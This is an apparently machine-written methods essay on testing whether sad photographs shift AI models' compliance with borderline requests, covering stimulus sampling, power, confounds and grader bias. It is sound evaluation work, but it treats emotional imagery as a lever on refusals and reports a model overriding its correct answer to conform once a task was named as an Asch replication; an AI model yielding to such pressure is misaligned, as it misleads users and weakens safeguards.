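If pictures behave like text, sad photographs will on average change compliance only slightly more or less than neutral ones, though particular pairs of photograph and request may show very large differences. Pictures might have a larger effect than text for two reasons. A picture usually adds far more tokens than a short sentence. Also, most of the text studies used questions with a correct answer, which limits how much emotion can change a capable model's response, and a borderline request has no correct answer. Pictures of kind and aggressive people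 also had a more consistent effect in the prisoner's dilemma than emotional text has had, but that experiment had no neutral pictures either.

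## What an experiment needs to show a real effect

Adding almost anything to a prompt can change a model's answer, so a tester who compares one sad photograph with one neutral one will often find a difference. A convincing experiment has to show that the emotion caused the difference and that other sad photographs would have the same effect.

### Lessons from the human failures

Most of the reasons behaviour priming failed suggest a rule for model studies. In the walking experiments, research assistants who expected a result helped produce it, so whoever scores a model's answers should not know which picture came with them. Small samples produced exaggerated effects, so a study needs enough independent observations to detect an effect of realistic size. Flexible analysis and unreported failures made chance results look reliable, so researchers should register their analysis in advance and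 publish every run. Defenders of the old results blamed hidden moderators only after replications had failed. Anyone who thinks the effect depends on the model or the kind of request should say how before collecting data.

In some ways, models are much easier to test than people. A researcher can collect thousands of answers in an afternoon and send exactly the same request with two different pictures. Each request can start a new conversation, whereas a person can't answer the same question twice as though for the first time. If a model's weights are public, another laboratory can also rerun the experiment on the identical model.

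Models that run on a company's servers are less dependable, because the company may change them without notice. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Zhicheng Lin, 2025) cites large shifts in GPT-4's performance between March and June 2023. Researchers can record the exact version and date, and alternate sad and neutral pictures so that an update during the experiment affects both equally.

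Answers from AI models are easy to collect, so researchers can run many comparisons, and the more they run, the more likely they are to find an effect by chance. Testing six models with four wordings and two kinds of request gives 48 comparisons. If pictures had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 91% chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level.

Collecting thousands of answers can't make up for using too few pictures. Ten thousand answers from one model to one photograph are like ten thousand trials of a priming experiment with one participant and one prime.

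### Why the pictures count as a sample

Researchers who use 30 sad pictures want to learn about sad pictures in general, so those 30 are a sample, just as participants are. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark warned that language researchers were checking whether their results would hold for new people but not for new words.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) showed in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* that the same oversight can seriously bias results in social psychology, including those of experiments that use pictures as primes. In extreme cases, according to Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, false positives can be at least ten times as common as intended, so a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time would give one at least half the time.

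Suppose emotion has no effect on compliance, but a model complies slightly more with some pictures than others for unknown reasons. A tester picks one sad and one neutral picture and collects 5,000 answers with each. If compliance is near 50%, a difference of 2 percentage points will be statistically significant. The difference between those two pictures is real, but it may have nothing to do with sadness. Wells and Windschitl (1999) recommend stimulus sampling, or using several examples of a category whenever the examples might differ.

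*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) shows that adding participants cannot fully compensate for having few stimuli, because the chance of detecting a real effect levels off, sometimes far below 100%. In one area of research it mentions, the average study had 80 participants but only 12 stimuli.

Evaluations of AI models have a similar problem, because their questions often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors in these cases. A standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be from the true value by chance, and the clustered version takes into account that answers within a group may be alike. On one reading test, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one.

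*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) extends Clark's argument to prompting studies, which often judge a prompt by a single reply. Many evaluations still have no error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for calculating them.

### How many pictures are enough?

Ong's results for Qwen 2.5 VL show how much the choice of picture can matter. Across the 30 kind pictures, Qwen defected an average of 59.57 times out of 200, with a standard deviation of 12.95. The variance is the square of that, about 168. If every picture had exactly the same effect, the counts would still vary by chance, with a variance of about

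200 × 0.298 × 0.702 ≈ 42

The remaining 126 comes from real differences between the pictures. Its square root is 11.2, so Qwen's underlying defection rate had a standard deviation of about 5.6 percentage points across kind pictures. Two kind pictures picked at random would differ by about 6 points on average, not much less than the 8.6-point gap between the kind and aggressive sets.

Treating all 6,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of √(0.298 × 0.702 / 6,000), or 0.59 percentage points. Using the standard deviation between pictures gives 12.95/√30, or 2.36 of the 200 answers per picture, which is 1.18 points. The true standard error is therefore twice the naive one, and the 6,000 answers contain only as much information as about 1,500 independent ones. Ong avoided treating answers as independent in the main experiment by comparing totals for each picture.

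The same variance shows how many pictures a new study would need. For two unrelated sets of pictures, the number in each set is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² s² / δ²

Here s² is the variance between pictures and δ is the difference the study should be able to detect. For a 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference), z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. A shift of 5 percentage points is 10 answers out of 200, so

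n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 168 / 10² ≈ 26.3

The study would need 27 pictures per condition. Detecting a 3-point shift, which is 6 answers out of 200, would take 74 pictures per condition.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against calculations based on the bell curve with fewer than a few hundred data points. In this example, the standard correction for small samples adds only about one picture per condition. But if a model almost always complies or almost always refuses, the counts will be far from bell-shaped, so a simulation is safer.

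The next table shows what happens if the number of answers per picture changes.

| Answers per picture | Pictures per condition for a 5-point shift | Pictures per condition for a 3-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 152 | 420 |
| 50 | 47 | 128 |
| 200 | 27 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 59 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 55 |

Collecting more than 200 answers per picture helps little. Using 47 pictures with 50 answers each works as well as using 27 with 200 each, and takes fewer than half as many answers. With only eight pictures per condition, even unlimited answers would give about a 40% chance of detecting a 5-point shift.

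When the answer is one token, as in Ong's game, and the model's probabilities are available, a researcher can use each option's probability directly and get the benefit of unlimited answers from a single run. Miller recommends this, but advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under study. For example, if a model's probability of answering "true" is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of questions, setting the temperature to zero turns every probability into 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions.

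The figures for Qwen may not apply to other models or tasks. Pixtral's results varied almost twice as much as Qwen's between kind pictures, so an experiment on Pixtral would need 97 pictures per condition to detect a 5-point shift. A small pilot study can give a better estimate of the number needed. For *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), researchers repeatedly drew smaller samples from their earlier data to see how precise their estimates would be at each sample size. They had changed their prompts since collecting those data and did not check whether the variation was still the same.

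Matching the pictures can reduce how many an experiment needs. If each sad picture has a neutral copy and the results for the two correlate at 0.5, 14 pairs are enough to detect a 5-point shift and 37 are enough to detect a 3-point shift. Ong also analysed the pictures in pairs, but had not designed the pairs to match. Qwen's differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 19.05 answers, slightly more than the 17.8 that random pairing would typically give, so the pairing added no precision.

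### Requests, wordings and models vary too

Even the best current models can respond differently to questions that people would consider equivalent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 simple questions in groups of four close variants. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their chance of answering all four variants correctly on four tries each averaged 85.8%.

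Getting one variant wrong was only a weak sign that a model would get the others wrong. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure had failures on just one variant. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model got wrong in early testing, so models are probably more consistent on ordinary questions.

Different models tended to fail on the same variant. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other three had 11 between them. Similarly, if ten models respond to one photograph of a crying child, something peculiar to that photograph may be affecting them all. Testing new photographs could reveal this, but testing an eleventh model would not.

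Judd and colleagues recommend treating both the primes and the items people respond to as samples, which in a compliance study means both the pictures and the requests. A result from one borderline request may be as hard to generalise as a result from one picture.

The wording of each request also matters. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports that labelling answer options with capital instead of lowercase letters raised vision-language models' accuracy by about 6 percentage points. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2025) reports that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had shown. Changes like these can shift results by as much as the effect a picture study is meant to detect, so each wording should appear equally often with sad and neutral pictures.

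### What else comes with a sad picture

Any picture can change compliance, so the main comparison should be between sad and neutral pictures. A blank image and a condition with no picture let researchers measure distraction separately.

Sad pictures may be darker or less colourful than neutral ones. Researchers can match the pictures' brightness and colour, then test copies that have been cut into small squares and shuffled. Shuffling keeps the overall brightness and colours but destroys the scene. If the shuffled sad and neutral pictures differ in their effect on compliance as much as the originals do, emotion is probably not the cause.

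The two pictures in each pair should also show the same objects. An AI image editor can make a calm copy of a picture of a crying child, but editing can leave traces. If the neutral picture is always the edited one, those traces could explain the result instead of the emotion. Researchers should edit a sad picture to make it neutral for half the pairs, and edit a neutral picture to make it sad for the other half. The pairs should also cover different subjects, because a test with 80 pictures of crying children would not show how models respond to other sad pictures.

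Researchers should leave out pictures with visible text, such as signs, labels or watermarks, because words in a picture can affect refusals more than the scene does. They should also check edited versions of the pictures for text, because image editors sometimes add lettering.

Implied relevance is the hardest problem to remove, because models tend to treat details in a prompt as clues to the wider situation. Lin describes a study in which researchers had a model simulate customers and raised a product's price from $5 to $8. As the price rose, the simulated customers at first became more likely to buy. The model seemed to infer that competitors' prices and other market conditions had changed too. Similarly, a model given a photograph of a crying child might infer that the child has something to do with the locked door.

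The prompt could explain that an app attaches a random picture to every message. But this might draw attention to the picture, or the model might not act on the explanation. Pixtral kept responding to pictures despite a prompt to ignore them.

Researchers can test whether the prompt's explanation of the picture works by using a picture that gives a strong hint but has little emotional content. For the door question, they could compare a photograph of a locksmith's van with one of an ordinary van. If the locksmith's van raises compliance only when the prompt doesn't explain the picture, the explanation works for at least one kind of hint. If a sad picture then still changes compliance when the prompt includes the same explanation, that is much better evidence of carry-over.

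### Blocked replies and biased grading

Safety filters can block replies even to harmless questions. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, this happened only with Anthropic's models, including on 1.6% of tries with Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers counted these blocks as failures, which lowered that model's consistency score from 67.4% to 63.0%, and published both figures. A compliance study should report filter blocks separately and show how the result changes if they don't count as refusals.

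If researchers left out only the sad pictures that a filter blocks, the remaining sad and neutral pictures would no longer match. Excluding suspicious students from the professor study had a similar effect. Researchers can avoid this by testing every picture in advance with an unrelated, harmless question and dropping both pictures in a pair if a filter blocks either one.

An experiment with tens of thousands of replies will probably need another model to grade them. If the grader sees the picture, the picture may change the grade even when it didn't change the reply. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 models as graders, and one of its tests added a random, unrelated picture to a text-only task. On a scale where 1 means the grades never changed, GPT-4.1 mini got 0.972 and Claude Opus 4.5 without reasoning got 0.814. Claude's grades therefore moved by an average of about 19%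 of the largest possible change, though some of that may be ordinary variation between runs.

The grader should see only the request and the reply, not the picture. A reply such as "I'm sorry she's so upset" would still reveal what the picture showed, so another program can remove such remarks before grading. Researchers can then ask the grader to guess whether the picture was sad or neutral. If it guesses better than chance, the replies still contain clues, although one of those clues could be a real effect on compliance. People should also grade a random sample of the replies to check the grader's results.

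### Models that recognise the experiment

A model's training data may include descriptions of priming experiments, so the model may produce the result expected of a participant. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) studied this possibility with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judge the lengths of lines after others have all given the same wrong answer. People go along with the wrong answer about a third of the time.

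Three open models almost never conformed when the prompt did not name the experiment. When the prompt said the task was a replication of Asch's experiment, gpt-oss-120B conformed 83.3% of the time, while the two Llama models still hardly ever did. In the replies where gpt-oss-120B conformed, it gave the correct answer and then overrode it.

Bose also invented a task with the same structure, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. On that task, naming the experiment raised gpt-oss-120B's conformity from zero to 39.2%. The increase is consistent with the model partly recalling the famous study, but Bose notes that the name could also have worked as an instruction to conform.

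A picture study should use ordinary-looking requests and not mention priming or experiments, so that the model is less likely to recognise the experiment and act out the expected result. Ong reworded the prisoner's dilemma to make models less likely to rely on what they had learned about it in training. Researchers can also add a small condition that names the experiment. If sad pictures change compliance only in that condition, the model is probably acting out an expected result. If they change it equally in both, acting is a less likely explanation, though the model could have recognised the experiment without being told. To help check this, researchers can ask the model in a separate conversation what the prompt seems to be testing.

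### A full design

The main study could use 80 pairs of sad and neutral pictures, with a cheerful version of each. The cheerful pictures would test whether any strong emotion has the same effect as sadness. People would rate the valence and arousal of every picture beforehand. Each model would also rate them, in separate conversations and with several wordings, as a manipulation check.

For each model, researchers would choose 300 borderline requests that it answers 20% to 80% of the time without a picture. They would add 100 clearly benign requests, which the model should almost always answer, to check for over-refusal. Each request would have four wordings, divided equally among the kinds of pictures.

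The main comparison would be between sad and neutral pictures on borderline requests, with the explanation that an app attached the picture at random. Other conditions would use:

- no picture
- a blank image
- shuffled versions of the pictures
- a short caption instead of the picture, such as "A child is crying in a kitchen"
- the original pictures without the explanation
- pictures with facts that bear on the request

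The captions help separate the picture's meaning from its appearance. If the sad and neutral captions differ in effect as much as the pictures do, the meaning is enough to explain the result. If only the pictures differ in effect, the cause might be a visual feature or a detail missing from the caption.

The study should include current models from several developers. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and one of the Gemini 4 models would be reasonable choices, along with two vision-language models with public weights, so that researchers can examine their internal activity. Five models are too few to represent all models, so the study should report each one's results separately.

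When both pictures and requests vary, the standard error (SE) of the average difference between sad and neutral pictures is approximately given by

SE² = σ_P²/P + σ_R²/R + σ_PR²/(P × R) + 2p(1 − p)/(P × R × K)

P is the number of picture pairs, R is the number of requests, K is the number of answers for each combination of picture and request, and p is the compliance rate. The effect of sadness varies by σ_P between picture pairs, by σ_R between requests, and by σ_PR between particular combinations of the two.

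This example assumes that those three standard deviations are 5.6, 10 and 20 percentage points, and that compliance is near 50%. The first figure follows from Qwen's results if the underlying defection rates within matched pairs have a correlation of 0.5. The other two are guesses that a pilot study should replace. With 80 pairs, 300 requests and one answer per combination, each model would give 48,000 answers in the main comparison, and the standard error would be 0.98 points. Using only eight pairs, with ten answers per combination, would give the same number of answers but a standard error of about 2.2 points.

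Before collecting these answers, researchers would register the model versions, temperature settings, grading rules and main analysis. They would also say whether they expect sad pictures to raise or lower compliance, because "priming" could predict either. Lin recommends limiting the main analysis to a few tests and correcting for their number, for example with the Holm method. With five models, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.01 (0.05/5) and the next smallest below 0.0125 (0.05/4). All other comparisons would count as exploratory, and the researchers would report any prompts they tried and dropped.

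The chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points in one model would be about 87% at the usual 5% threshold, but 69% at the corrected 1% threshold. Researchers would need more pictures and requests to raise the second figure to at least 80%.

### How to show that an effect is negligible

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that pictures have no effect, because the study may have been too imprecise to detect one. For a negative result to be informative, researchers need to decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter. Three percentage points would be a reasonable choice, because the generous estimate of the effect on people would raise a 50% compliance rate by 4.5 points. For requests where a single bad answer could cause serious harm, the threshold should be much smaller.

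An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out effects of 3 points or more in either direction. It combines two tests, one of whether the true effect is above −3 points and one of whether it is below 3 points. Using a 5% threshold for each is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −3 and 3. With a standard error of 0.98, possible results include:

| Estimated effect | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
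|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | −1.2 to 2.0 | Any effect is smaller than 3 points |
| 1.5 points | −0.1 to 3.1 | Inconclusive |
| 2.0 points | 0.4 to 3.6 | There is an effect, but it may be too small to matter |
| 6.0 points | 4.4 to 7.6 | The effect is larger than 3 points |

If sad pictures made no difference, this study would have about an 85% chance of showing that any effect is smaller than 3 points. A much larger study could find a statistically significant effect that is too small to matter, as may have happened when thousands of students rated Ronald's hostility.

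### Which results would support each route

The four routes from picture to answer predict different patterns:

| Route | Supporting results |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Compliance follows the facts in the picture. A calm child locked in a room has about the same effect as a crying one. |
| Hint | Sad pictures change compliance when the prompt doesn't explain them, but not when it says an app chose them at random. |
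| Distraction | Blank and neutral pictures change compliance compared with no picture, and sad pictures have no further effect. |
| Carry-over | Sad and neutral pictures still differ with the explanation, across many pairs and wordings, while the locksmith's van no longer has an effect. |

Carry-over needs the most support because it is the explanation left after the others are ruled out. The case for it would be stronger if sadder pictures had larger effects and the shuffled versions had none. In the models with public weights, testing whether the effect shrinks when the emotion vector is removed could strengthen the case further.

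Pictures may affect compliance in more than one way at once. Suppose sad pictures raise compliance by 6 points when the prompt doesn't explain them and by 2 points when it does. About 4 points would then come from the model treating the picture as a hint. Carry-over would account for at most the other 2, because the explanation may not have removed the hint completely.
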